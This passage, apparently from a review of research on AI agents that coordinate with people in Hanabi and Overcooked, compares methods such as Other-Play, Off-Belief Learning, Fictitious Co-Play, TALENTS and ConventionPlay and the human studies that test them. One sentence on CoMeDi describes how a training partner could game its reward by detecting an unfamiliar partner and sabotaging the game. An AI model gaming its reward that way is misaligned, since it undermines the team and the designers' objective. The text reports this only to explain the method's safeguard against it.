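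A Hanabi agent from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory is a partial answer to both objections. In *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, Kantack (2021) fitted a clone to 376 of the author's own decisions and trained an agent to play well with it. The system's strategy consists of twelve weights, so it needed little data. In a contest with 21 players it had never played with, the agent averaged 16.5 points, about 4 more than an "off-belief" agent trained without human data.

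The trained agent did more than imitate its author. It put more than five times as much weight on safe discards as the clone did, and Kantack suggests that it took over this job because it judged discards better than people do. A model of one consistent player can evidently help an agent work with strangers. But the twelve factors also came from people, and several of them describe a common human convention, so the agent contained far more human knowledge than the 376 decisions did.

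### Turning human behaviour into rules

Designers can also use human data to find principles to give the agent. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, using a game about crossing a junction. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and both can speed up or slow down. Players lose points for changing speed and earn 50 for crossing first. A collision erases both scores and brings a further penalty.

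The researchers recorded 3,456 encounters between 96 people and compared the successful ones with the failures. Three things distinguished the successes:

- *The outcome was predictable.* It became clear early on who would cross first.
- *The players' priorities were complementary.* One claimed the right of way and the other gave it up.
- *The players recognised who had the advantage.* The one with the better starting position or speed usually went first.

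They then tested five language models against recordings of human players. Given only a description of the task, three models raised the estimated risk of a collision but did not cross first more often than people did. Telling the models to avoid risk made them cross first less often than people did. Adding the three principles improved the coordination of all five.

For live play, Yang and colleagues transferred the principles to smaller, faster policies. The resulting agent scored nearly four times as much with people as a baseline strategy did, and 43% more than pairs of people. The fourfold figure is hard to interpret because collision penalties are so large that avoiding a few collisions can change a total enormously. None of these agents came from self-play, and an encounter at a junction requires much less shared convention than a game of Hanabi. The study is relevant mainly because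 it shows that an agent can fit people without copying their every move or always giving way.

### Other-Play: removing the meaning of labels

Other-Play needs no recordings of people. It targets conventions that depend on arbitrary labels, such as using "red" to mean "play your newest card". Where ordinary self-play maximises $J(p,p)$, Other-Play maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[ J(p, \phi(p)) \right]$$

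Here $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged, and $\phi(p)$ is the same policy with its labels swapped accordingly. The $\mathbb{E}$ means that the agent maximises its average score over all such relabellings.

In Hanabi, the training program shuffles the names of the five colours separately for each player before every game. It changes the cards and hints together, so a hint still points out the right cards. But when one agent hints "red", its partner sees a different colour name four times out of five. A code tied to "red" therefore fails most of the time, and the agents learn not to use it. Number hints mean the same to both players, so the agents can still build conventions on those.

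Hu and colleagues found that this change barely lowered their agents' self-play scores. The basic agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves before the change and 23.93 after it, while their cross-play score rose from 2.52 to 15.32. For agents that had also practised predicting which of their own cards were playable, the cross-play score rose from 17.65 to 22.07.

Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. With the Other-Play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two ($p = 0.004$). In this study, players kept their points after losing all their lives, so the averages are not comparable with those for piKL3.

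The self-play agent in this test had averaged 20.99 points in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting points, but this good score was a poor guide to how well it would do with people.

Other-Play's two main limits are that the designer must know the game's symmetries and supply them to the program, and that shuffling leaves some conventions intact. Hu and colleagues found one agent that used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that works however the colours are named.

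### Off-Belief Learning: starting without conventions

A self-play agent interprets its partner's past moves on the assumption that the partner uses the same policy. Once both copies begin to use a code, this assumption reinforces it. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, removed this feedback by making different assumptions about the past and the future. The agent interprets past moves as if a fixed policy, $\pi_0$, had chosen them. When it plans ahead, it assumes that both players will follow the policy it is learning, $\pi_1$. The value of action $a$ after history $\tau$ is

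$$Q(a \mid \tau) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim B_{\pi_0}(\tau)} \left[ r(s,a) + V^{\pi_1}(s') \right]$$

Here $B_{\pi_0}(\tau)$ gives the probability of each possible situation $s$, assuming that $\pi_0$ made all the earlier moves. The immediate reward is $r$, and $V^{\pi_1}(s')$ is the expected future reward from the next situation.

At first, $\pi_0$ chooses moves at random. The researchers show the effect in a small game where Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog and Bob cannot. Bob earns the team 10 points for a correct guess, loses 10 for a wrong one and can collect 0.5 by not guessing. Alice's options include these:

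- *Turn on a light.* This is free, but Bob treats it as a random act that tells him nothing. Guessing is worth 0 on average, so he takes the 0.5.
- *Leave the game.* The team gets 1 point.
- *Remove a barrier.* This costs 5 points, but Bob can then see the pet. He guesses correctly, and the team ends up with 5.

The off-belief agent removes the barrier. Self-play agents instead use the light as a code, so they earn 10 points with a partner who shares the code and lose 10 with a partner who learned the opposite one.

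The policy from this first round of training, level 1, becomes the new $\pi_0$ for level 2, and repeating this step produces the series of levels that Fukushima and Puphal studied. In theory, each level has only one possible result, so separate training runs should reach the same one. The averages below are for two-player Hanabi, with lost games counted as zero.

| Agent | With a copy | With another training run | With a clone of human players |
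|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 reached almost 21 points without relying on conventions, so conventions account for only about the last 3 points of the best scores. Other-Play agents cooperated well with one another but badly with the clone. Their number-based convention still works however the colours are shuffled, but human players did not necessarily share it.

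The clone is not a real partner, and even level 4 scored about 7 points less with it than with a copy of itself. Some of that gap may come from the clone's mistakes. The guarantee of a single result also applies only when players take turns. In games such as Overcooked, where both cooks move at once, the designer has to choose an order for their moves, and that choice can change the policy. Hu and colleagues also point out that their agents, unlike people, cannot establish new conventions in the middle of a game.

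### Fictitious Co-Play: practising with many partners

A designer can also give the agent so many partners that it cannot rely on any one convention. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, did this in Overcooked with a method called Fictitious Co-Play:

- *Train a group of self-play agents.* The 32 agents differed only in their random starting points, so they could settle on different conventions.
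- *Save three versions of each.* One was untrained, one earned about half its eventual score, and one was fully trained. The incomplete versions stood in for less skilled players.
- *Train a new agent with all 96.* The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to their habits. It had a memory, so it could respond to what its partner had done earlier in the game.

When the training group included incomplete versions of the agents, the agent and a clone of human players delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the group contained only finished agents. Raising the number of self-play agents from 4 to 32 increased deliveries from 8.4 to 10.6, but raising it to 128 added only 0.2 more.

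Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games, four in each of the five kitchens, and earned 10 cents for every soup. The partners included self-play agents, agents from a population that had trained together, and agents trained with a human clone. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any of the others:

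| Compared with | Difference in deliveries | Preference for the Fictitious Co-Play agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | $t(1707) = 12.3$, $p < 0.001$ | $p < 0.001$ |
| Population training | $t(1707) = 8.2$, $p < 0.001$ | $p = 0.011$ |
| Training with a human clone | $t(1707) = 7.8$, $p < 0.001$ | $p = 0.047$ |

A larger $t$ means the difference is larger relative to its uncertainty. The agents' behaviour suggests why people did better. The Fictitious Co-Play agent spent more of its time moving than the other agents in every kitchen but one, probably because it got stuck behind its partner less often. In kitchens with two pots, it used both about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly preferred one.

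This is good evidence that an agent can learn to work with people without any human data. It is weaker evidence against using human data, because the researchers recorded only five games between people in each kitchen and trained the clone partner on half of that data. They suggest that combining varied partners with human-like ones might work better.

### Whether a half-trained agent resembles a beginner

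Biswas, Guan and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Pitfalls of Learning to Cooperate with Self Play Agents*, challenged the idea that partly trained agents can represent less skilled people. In Overcooked, they found that self-play agents learn differently from people, and that a partly trained agent behaved very differently from a person of low skill. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late in its training, whereas people learn them early.

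The results with people still stand, but the criticism suggests another explanation for them. Partly trained partners wander, leave things in odd places and fail to finish jobs. An agent that trains with them meets many situations that two skilled copies would never create. Gessler and colleagues found that unfamiliar situations cause many failures in Overcooked, so partly trained partners may help mainly by providing variety. If that is right, the method could still fail with beginners whose mistakes are unlike those of the training partners.

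### Partners with other preferences and conventions

One way to get more human-like variety is to train partners that pursue something besides soup. Chao Yu and colleagues proposed this in 2023 under the name Hidden-Utility Self-Play. They assume that a person's choices reflect private preferences as well as the score. A simple version of a partner's reward might be

$$r_{\text{partner}} = w_1 \times \text{onions potted} + w_2 \times \text{plates collected} + w_3 \times \text{soups served}$$

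The program draws the weights at random and trains a partner to maximise this reward, alongside an agent that receives the normal reward. It repeats this with many sets of weights, keeps a varied selection of the partners and trains a final agent with them. If $w_1$ is negative and $w_2$ is positive, for example, the partner avoids onions and collects plates. The final agent never sees the weights, so it has to infer this preference from the partner's behaviour and bring the onions itself. A finished self-play agent would be unlikely to avoid onions, because the team would make fewer soups. The designer still has to decide which events a person might care about.

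Sarkar and colleagues' method, CoMeDi, looks for different conventions instead. It trains partners one after another, and rewards each new one for scoring well with a copy of itself but badly with earlier partners. A new partner could exploit this rule by detecting when it is not playing with its copy and then sabotaging the game. CoMeDi therefore uses "mixed play", in which an earlier partner takes some of the moves at the start and two copies of the new one finish the game. This trains the new partner to play well from positions that an earlier partner helped create, which discourages sabotage.

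### Varying the kitchen as well

Most of these Overcooked agents trained in the kitchen where they would later work. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They built on a 2025 finding by Jha and colleagues that self-play agents cooperate better with people if they train in many different kitchens, even when their only partners are copies of themselves.

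Training in varied environments does not remove every convention. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a game in which two players score by both going to the same goal, out of two. Agents trained by self-play on many goal positions coped well with new positions but did worse with new partners. In Overcooked's Coordination Ring, agents trained in varied kitchens still went different ways from the same corner.

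The Cross-Environment Co-Play method first trains several self-play agents in a wide range of computer-generated kitchens and saves early, middle and late versions of each. A new agent then trains with these partners in the same range of kitchens. It also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner's move.

The researchers tested the agent with 73 people, each in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Everyone played one game of 200 timesteps with each of six types of agent, including Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and the self-play agents trained in varied kitchens. The new agent's average score was significantly higher than that of every alternative. People also rated it the most adaptive and said it got in their way less. It had never trained in either kitchen, while the agents trained in a single kitchen were tested in that same kitchen.

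By the researchers' own measure, the partners in CoMeDi's training group differed more from one another (0.43, where 0 means that they all act alike) than those in the new method's group (0.30). More variety among partners was therefore not enough to produce the best teammate. Removing the prediction task lowered scores with other AI agents, but the researchers did not test this with people. They also tested only two of the usual kitchens with people and did not include an agent trained with a human clone.

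This method also uses partly trained agents as partners, so Biswas and colleagues' criticism applies to it, though one result offers a limited answer. Zhang and colleagues trained a program to tell from the agent's internal state whether its partner came from early, middle or late in training. When the partner was a person, the program's estimate loosely tracked how much Overcooked experience the person reported. Partly trained agents may have enough in common with inexperienced people to be useful training partners, even if their behavior differs in detail.

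### What people still have to learn

A natural convention can still be the wrong one for a particular partner. Hu and Sadigh's instructed Hanabi agents used two familiar human conventions, but people did badly until they read which kind of hint their agent used. One version of the Other-Play agent often used a colour hint to mean "save this card". Hu and colleagues considered this easy to understand but not typical of experienced players, so even an expert would have to learn it.

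Experts may also have to find out which of their habits the agent can follow. In the test with strangers, they averaged 23.14 points with one another and 19.29 with piKL3. Experts who played piKL3 repeatedly averaged 22.23. Learning about the agent may explain part of that difference, but these experts also knew which agent they were playing and earned money for each point, which could also have raised their scores.

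People who play with an adaptable agent also have to work out how its behaviour depends on theirs. In one Coordination Ring situation, an agent trained by Zhang and colleagues' method tended to put its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was well trained. With a poorly trained partner, it more often walked to a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would be started. If the agent responds to people the same way, a person who gets better at the game may find that it no longer does what they had learned to expect.

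Some of Strouse and colleagues' participants found it easiest to work with a partner that kept to one job, because they could take the other. A partner that keeps changing what it does can undo this arrangement. If a person and an agent meet in a corridor and both step aside in the same direction, they still block each other.

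## The view that person and agent should both adapt

Supporters of mutual adaptation want people and agents to adjust to each other. The person still learns the agent's habits, but the agent also works out how this particular person plays, and either partner can move the team to a new strategy. Two people who block each other in a corridor usually adjust in this way within a step or two, when one of them stops or waves the other through.

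### Why fitting the agent to people may not be enough

People change as they play. Carroll and colleagues' participants learned to keep a corner clear for the agent, so an agent fitted to people's first game may suit them less well by their tenth. Ni, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Agent Architecture for Real-time Human-Agent Teaming*, compared one player's actions with a set of known policies and found that the closest match changed even within a one-minute game.

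The best joint strategy may also be one that neither partner would start with. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, used an Overcooked kitchen called Optional Collaboration, where soups with mixed ingredients earn more and cooks can make them by passing ingredients across a central counter. Two hand-written programs that passed ingredients scored 408 points, compared with 306 for two that worked separately, even though passing took extra time. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play averaged only 295 with its training partner, and people who played with it did not get far beyond 306. If each partner only fits in with what the other already does, neither tries passing ingredients.

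The same researchers played Coordination Ring with Carroll and colleagues' human-aware agent and tried passing objects across the counter. The agent stood still for about 80% of the remaining time, and the team scored nothing. When the person followed the agent's clockwise route instead, the team scored 40. This was a single demonstration, but it shows how a person can adapt to a strategy they like less.

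The burden of adaptation also needs a different target when the agent changes. The earlier formula compared each round with the score of two copies of a fixed agent. If the agent's policy in round $t$ is $p_t$ and $J^*$ is the best score any pair of policies could reach, the burden becomes

$$B = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ J^* - J(p_t,h_t) \right]$$

By this measure, two partners who fit each other perfectly still lose points if they settle on a poor convention. In Optional Collaboration, a team that works separately loses at least 102 points a game.

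### Choosing from a library of policies

Early experiments used Team Space Fortress, a game in which two players fly spaceships and try to destroy a rotating fortress. One player, the bait, flies into range and draws fire. While the fortress shoots, its shield opens at the back, and the other player, the shooter, fires through the gap. The team's score is the number of times it destroys the fortress in one minute.

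Li, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Individualized Mutual Adaptation in Human-Agent Teams*, prepared 13 bait policies and 11 shooter policies, using reinforcement learning, hand-written rules and imitation of people. They paired the baits with the shooters and recorded the scores. No shooter was best for every bait. One shooter averaged 8.1 with one bait but 3.2 with another. The second bait scored 5.1 with a different shooter, whose overall average was lower than the first shooter's.

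During play, the agent checks which stored policy would have been most likely to choose the person's recent actions. For a stored policy $\pi$ and the last $T$ actions, the similarity is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The agent takes the policy with the highest value, looks up its best partner in the table and plays as that partner.

The table came from games between agents, so the researchers checked whether it also applied to people. In games between 54 people and unchanging agents, teams scored higher when the person played more like the agent's best partner in the table. For human shooters, this resemblance accounted for 70% of the variation in scores. Skill may explain some of this relationship, since a good player is more likely to resemble a well-trained policy.

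In Ni and colleagues' pilot, adaptive agents did slightly better with people than two of the best fixed policies, but the difference was not significant. Li and colleagues then recruited 134 people for a larger experiment and kept data from 71. Each person played 15 games in one of three groups:

- *Adaptive.* Before each game, the agent chose the best partner for the way the person had played the previous one.
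- *Fixed.* The agent kept one randomly chosen policy throughout, so only the person could adapt.
- *Random.* The agent switched to a randomly chosen policy before every game, which gave the person little chance to learn its habits.

Among people who played as the shooter, the adaptive group scored 42.3% more than the random group ($p = 0.008$). The adaptive group's overall lead over the fixed group was not significant ($p = 0.122$). It led both groups in games 6 to 8 ($p < 0.01$), but people in the fixed group then closed the gap. The agent's adaptation seems to have sped up the team's progress without raising the level it eventually reached. The researchers compared separate periods only after finding that the groups improved at different rates, so the early lead needs confirming.

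People who played as the bait did about equally well in all three groups. The adaptive agent identified most of these players as the same type and chose the same shooter policy 90% of the time. Either people play the bait in similar ways, or the library lacked the policies needed to distinguish them.

### Learning the types of partner from data

A hand-built library covers only the styles its designers thought of. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes TALENTS, an agent that learns the types from recorded games between other agents. The researchers trained it in four steps:

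- *Record varied play.* They paired the members of a population of trained agents with one another and saved the games.
- *Turn each style into numbers.* A network compressed a stretch of one player's actions into a short list of numbers, from which it could predict that player's next few actions. Players with similar habits get similar lists.
- *Group the lists.* A clustering program sorted them into distinct types.
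- *Train a response to each type.* In every training game, the program chose a type and generated a partner that played that way. The agent knew the type and learned which actions to favour or avoid with it.

The network stays frozen during play, and only the agent's estimate of the partner's type changes. Each of the $K$ types has a weight $w_c$, and after the partner takes action $a$, the agent updates the weights in two stages:

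$$\tilde{w}_c \propto w_c \, P_c(a)^{\eta}, \qquad w_c^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{w}_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here $P_c(a)$ is the probability that a partner of type $c$ would take that action, and $\eta$ sets how much a single action counts. The second stage takes a fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight and shares it equally among the types. The agent then plays its response to the type with the most weight.

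The sharing matters when a partner changes strategy. Suppose there are two types, A and B, with $\eta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The partner first takes ten actions, each six times as likely under A, which brings A's weight to about 0.94. The partner then switches to actions that are six times as likely under B. B's weight exceeds A's after two of these actions. Without the sharing, this would take eleven, because the first ten would only make the weights equal.

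The researchers tested this by switching the agent's partner halfway through a game. A version of TALENTS without the sharing stage failed to update its estimate and scored less in the second half.

Their tests used a harder form of Overcooked, with two recipes, three cooking stations and a bonus for quick deliveries. TALENTS had the highest average score with unfamiliar AI partners in three of the four kitchens. In the fourth, Forced Coordination, it did worse than an agent trained directly with the population. The researchers think it had trained too much in that kitchen with generated partners too unskilled to earn any reward.

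They also recruited 119 people, who each played one four-minute round with each of three agents in a single kitchen. Teams scored significantly more with TALENTS than with an agent trained directly with the population or one trained with generated partners that were not sorted into types ($p < 0.05$ for both). People also rated TALENTS as more fluent and more trustworthy than the population-trained agent. The reported statistics imply that the score analysis included only about 86 people and the ratings analysis about 64, after the researchers removed inactive players and people who failed attention checks.

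Each person met each agent only once, so the result covers first meetings, not longer partnerships. TALENTS can choose only among the responses it has already learned. If someone plays unlike any of the recorded agents, it will pick the nearest type, and its response to that type may not work for that person.

### Learning a set of skills

In *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) divided the agent into two parts, as Fernandes and Sardinha did. A manager with a memory watches the game and selects one of five or six skills, and a worker chooses each action according to that skill. The agent developed the skills itself, and learned when to stop using each one, while playing with a varied group of 16 partners.

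Agents of this kind often learn several skills that all do the same thing, which leaves the manager with no real choice. To prevent this, the researchers gave the worker an extra reward for making its skills distinct:

$$r_{\text{extra}} = \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s,z) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

KL measures how much the worker's action probabilities under skill $z$ differ from its average probabilities across all skills. Suppose the manager uses two skills equally often. If the worker goes left half the time and right half the time under both skills, the extra reward is 0. If it always goes left under one and always goes right under the other, the extra reward is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The formula does not include the partner, so the agent still has to learn from the game's score which skill suits which partner.

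Twenty-four people played all five standard layouts with this agent and with HiPT, an earlier agent that also has a manager and a worker. The last column below is calculated from the averages.

| Layout | With HiPT | With the new agent | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 80 | 118 | 48% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 136 | 198 | 46% |
| Coordination Ring | 46 | 60 | 30% |
| Counter Circuit | 40 | 63 | 58% |
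| Forced Coordination | 20 | 35 | 75% |

Ahmad and colleagues give the improvement as 22% to 47%, which does not match these averages, and they report no significance tests for the averages. A Fictitious Co-Play agent would have been a tougher comparison than HiPT, since it had outscored HiPT in every layout when both played with a clone of human players. The new agent outscored both when playing with the clone, but people never played with the Fictitious Co-Play agent. The evidence for TALENTS is therefore stronger, although no experiment has compared it with the new agent.

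### Leading as well as following

An agent that responds only to its partner's current strategy will go along with a poor one, even if the partner could easily switch. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) trained an agent to find out whether its partner can change. Some of its training partners followed a single convention, while others could follow several but never all of them. The agent had to try a more valuable convention, see whether the partner followed, and give up if it did not.

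Such a probe is worthwhile only if the partnership lasts long enough. Suppose the team scores 6 points a round with the partner's convention and 10 with a better one. The agent tries the better one for two rounds, during which the team scores nothing, and the partner then switches with probability $q$. Over $n$ rounds, the team scores $6n$ if the agent follows the partner from the start, and $(6+4q)(n-2)$ on average if it probes. Probing gives the higher average score if the partnership lasts more than eight rounds when $q$ is 0.5, or more than 32 when $q$ is 0.1.

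In one test, two agents had 20 rounds to match each other's actions, and each matching pair was worth a different amount. Most agents trained by other methods adopted a rigid partner's convention within three rounds, while the ConventionPlay agent kept probing for three to six rounds. On a normalised scale, the ConventionPlay agent averaged 36.6 with rigid partners and 52.6 with adaptable ones, compared with 37.4 and 24.0 for Fictitious Co-Play. A version of Sarkar and colleagues' CoMeDi averaged 29.0 with rigid partners and 48.1 with adaptable ones.

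In another game, two workers had to choose among several ways of building an object with different tools. When paired with adaptable partners, agents trained by methods other than ConventionPlay often deadlocked. Neither worker led, and both repeated actions that committed them to nothing while they waited for each other. When each way of building the object had a different value, ConventionPlay's average score was 53.7, compared with 14.5 for Fictitious Co-Play and less than 10 for every other method.

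Sriraman and colleagues tested their agent only with other programs. A person might mistake a probe for an error, or might accept the new convention just as the agent abandons it.

### Moves that reveal a goal early

An agent can lead only if its partner can tell what its goal is. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of a robot's movements. A movement is predictable if an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect it, which usually means it is efficient. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it early.

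The observer updates their belief about the robot's goal as it moves, much as the viewers in Huang and colleagues' model inferred a car's priorities from its paths. The researchers scored a path's legibility by averaging the observer's belief in the true goal over the movement, giving more weight to the early part.

Suppose a cook has to reach a pot three squares up and three to the left, and another pot is three squares up and three to the right. The cook can make the moves up and left in any order and still arrive in six steps. If the cook goes up first, an observer who expects a shortest path gives each pot a probability of 0.5 until the fourth step. If the cook goes left first, the observer knows the goal after one step. Each route's score is the average probability the observer gives the correct pot, with weights that fall from 6 to 1 over the six steps. The upward route scores about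 0.64 and the leftward route scores 1.

The legible route takes no longer than the other, but self-play does not reward the cook for choosing it. If the two pots were side by side, the cook might have to swing wide to show which one it was heading for. That path would be slower, and it would look odd to a partner who already knew the goal.

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) reported that people worked more fluently with a robot when its movements were legible than when they were merely predictable. But a legible movement reveals only the agent's current goal, not the conventions it relies on its partner to follow.

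### Swapping roles

Human teams sometimes train by switching jobs, so that each member learns what the others need. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, tried this with a task where a person places screws and a robot drills them. Some people like to place all the screws first, while others want the robot to drill each one as soon as it is placed.

In ordinary reward-based training, the person scores the robot's actions, and the robot learns to choose the ones that score well. In cross-training, the partners alternate between their usual roles and swapped ones. In the usual roles, the robot learns what the person tends to do next. After the swap, the person demonstrates how they would like the robot's job done, and the robot learns from this. The person also sees the task from the robot's side, so both partners can revise their expectations.

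The researchers compared the two methods with 36 people. After cross-training, the person and the robot spent 71% more time working simultaneously, and the person spent 41% less time waiting. People also trusted the robot more. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from switching roles, because a demonstration gives the robot more information than a score does. The task was also much simpler than Hanabi or Overcooked.

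A self-play agent has practised every role, but only with itself. Swapping roles with the agent could show the person how it does their job. The swap would also give the agent a demonstration to learn from, if its designers allowed its policy to change.

### Letting people edit the agent's rules

With demonstrations and probes, each partner has to infer what the other prefers. Paleja and colleagues instead let people change the agent's policy directly. Their agent chose jobs such as "get an onion" by following a small decision tree trained with reinforcement learning. Between rounds, people could add or remove questions in the tree and change the actions they led to. The tree could have at most 16 outcomes.

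The experiment included 50 people, with ten in each of five groups. Everyone played four rounds in Forced Coordination and four in Optional Collaboration.

- *Editing.* The person could change the tree after each round.
- *Automatic changes.* The agent updated a model of the person from their recent play and trained with it for five minutes. If the new policy was worse, it kept the old one. The person then saw the tree.
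- *Viewing.* The person saw the tree, which never changed.
- *No view.* The agent used the same unchanging tree, but the person did not see it.
- *Fictitious Co-Play.* The person played with an unchanging neural network trained by this method.

In Optional Collaboration, people who could edit the tree scored higher than those who could only look at it. Scores also rose significantly over the four rounds in the editing group and in the group with automatic changes ($p < 0.01$ for each). Seeing the tree without being able to change it had no measurable benefit.

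In simulations before the study, the neural network outscored the tree in Optional Collaboration, averaging 295 points to the tree's 171. With people, the network's lead over the editing group in this kitchen was not significant. In Forced Coordination, the network did significantly better than all four groups with trees, and no group improved significantly from round to round. A few people in the editing group beat the network group's best score in the last two rounds, after their group's average initially dropped.

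These results support editing as a way to improve a readable agent, but they give a designer little reason to replace a strong neural network with a weaker tree just so people can edit it.

### Setting the agent's behaviour directly

McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, gave people simpler controls. In training, their Overcooked agent earned extra rewards or penalties whenever it delivered a soup, put an onion in a pot or plated a soup itself. As in Hidden-Utility Self-Play, the program drew the weights for these rewards and penalties at random, but it also gave them to the agent as input, so the agent learned a different way of playing for each combination. A person can then set the weights by choosing "encourage", "neutral" or "discourage" for each kind of job.

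The researchers first tested the agent with its controls hidden and set to neutral. Fifty-nine people compared it with an ordinary self-play agent in 45-second rounds. In four of the five layouts, teams delivered significantly more soups with the adjustable agent, and most people preferred it. In the fifth, Forced Coordination, it brought no improvement, because one cook does all three adjustable jobs and changing the weights adds no variety to the other role.

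In the second experiment, 116 people each played ten rounds in each of two layouts. In each layout, they played three rounds with a partner whose settings they could choose, three with a partner whose settings they could see but not change, and three with a partner whose settings were hidden. They then picked one of these partners for the last round. Most picks were for the partner they could control.

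People also rated this partner as more effective and more enjoyable than the one with visible but fixed settings, even after the researchers allowed for differences in score. On a 21-step scale, control over the settings added 0.94 to the effectiveness rating, about as much as one and a half extra soups did. Control made no difference to how predictable the partner seemed, so seeing the settings was apparently enough to make it predictable. When an agent did not seem to follow its settings, its ratings for effectiveness and enjoyment fell further if the person had chosen those settings.

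Control did not always lead to the highest score. In three layouts, participants tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other settings scored as high or higher. McDonald and Gonzalez think participants were giving up points to get a partner with a clear role.

### When both partners keep changing

Critics of mutual adaptation worry that two learners will each keep adjusting to behaviour the other has just dropped. Suppose a person goes clockwise around a kitchen and the agent goes anticlockwise, and after each failed round both copy the direction the other has just used. They will swap directions every time and never match. If only the person adapted, the two would match in the second round.

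Ni and colleagues warn that stable adaptation can be difficult when people adjust to a changing agent. People in the random group of Li and colleagues' experiment had a related problem. They met a new policy in every game, so they could not build on what they had learned.

The usual reply is that the agent should change more slowly than the person. In the kitchen example, the agent could wait for a second failure before switching, and the team would then match in the next round. In the Team Space Fortress pilot, agents that based their choice on a longer stretch of play tended to do better, though the sample was small. The choice of $\alpha$ in TALENTS involves the same trade-off. With a larger value, the agent notices a new strategy sooner but may also mistake one odd action for a change of plan.

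Controls avoid much of the chasing because the person knows when and how the agent will change, but using them takes effort. Paleja and colleagues' participants rated the tree editor's usability at 58 on average, with some scores above 75 and others below 35. In Optional Collaboration, people who were already familiar with decision trees improved more. Settings like McDonald and Gonzalez's don't require that knowledge, and anyone who doesn't want to use them can leave them on neutral.

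People also have to know what to ask the agent for. No group in Optional Collaboration came near the 408 points that two simple programs earned by passing ingredients, even though one group could rewrite the agent's rules. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent could steer its partner towards a better combination of policies once the team's scores stop improving. ConventionPlay does something similar, but so far only with simulated partners.

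## Disputed question: how much do teams lose, and is the strategy to blame?

For some teams, the agent's strategy may not be the main obstacle, although supporters of all four views treat it as such. If an agent acts too fast for a person to follow, knowing its conventions will help only a little. If the person would do badly with any partner, most of the lost points are not due to the agent.

Suppose two copies of an agent make ten soups in a game, while the agent and a person make four. At least four things could explain the missing six:

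- *Unfamiliar conventions.* The person goes round the kitchen the wrong way or misreads a hint. Hu and Sadigh came closest to isolating this cause when they let people read one Hanabi agent's rule but not another's.
- *Speed.* The agent makes several moves while the person is still deciding on one. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, isolated speed by running one policy at two different rates.
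- *Lack of skill.* One of the partners would do badly with anybody. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a weak partner held back even the "gold standard" agent.
- *Dislike of the partner.* The person finds the agent so frustrating that they stop trying. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, separated people's opinions from their results by comparing two agents that scored about equally with them.

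### What counts as a loss

Let $h$ be the person's current way of playing, and $h^*$ the best they could manage with this agent after unlimited practice. The loss then splits into two parts:

$$J(p,p) - J(p,h) = \left[J(p,p) - J(p,h^*)\right] + \left[J(p,h^*) - J(p,h)\right]$$

The first bracket contains the points this person could never earn with this agent, for instance because they react too slowly. The second contains the points they lose because they have not yet learned the agent's conventions or are not trying. If practice would bring the team in the example up to seven soups, each bracket accounts for three of the six missing soups.

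Few experiments run long enough to find $J(p,h^*)$, so researchers instead compare the mixed team with two copies of the agent, with two people, or with the same person and a different agent. If they use two copies of the agent, the measured loss includes the effect of the person's own limits. Most of that effect drops out when the same person plays with a different agent, because those limits affect both teams' scores.

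### Two agents in the same kitchen

Nalepka, Gregory-Dunsmore and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction Flexibility in Artificial Agents Teaming with Humans*, compared Carroll and colleagues' self-play and human-aware agents in this way, using a slightly modified Coordination Ring. The analysis covers 42 people, who each played up to three two-minute games with each agent. They served an average of 10.29 soups a game with the human-aware agent and 7.57 with the self-play agent, or 26% fewer ($p < 0.001$).

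People and agents could all act four times a second, and the same people played with both agents, so neither speed nor the people's skill can explain much of the difference. The difference has to come from the agents' policies.

But a policy can fail for reasons other than an unfamiliar convention. Both players stood still for 28.1% of the game with the self-play agent and 19.7% with the human-aware agent. Perhaps each was waiting for the other to move first. The agent may also have frozen in a situation that never came up in training, as Gessler and colleagues saw when people played with Carroll and colleagues' agents online.

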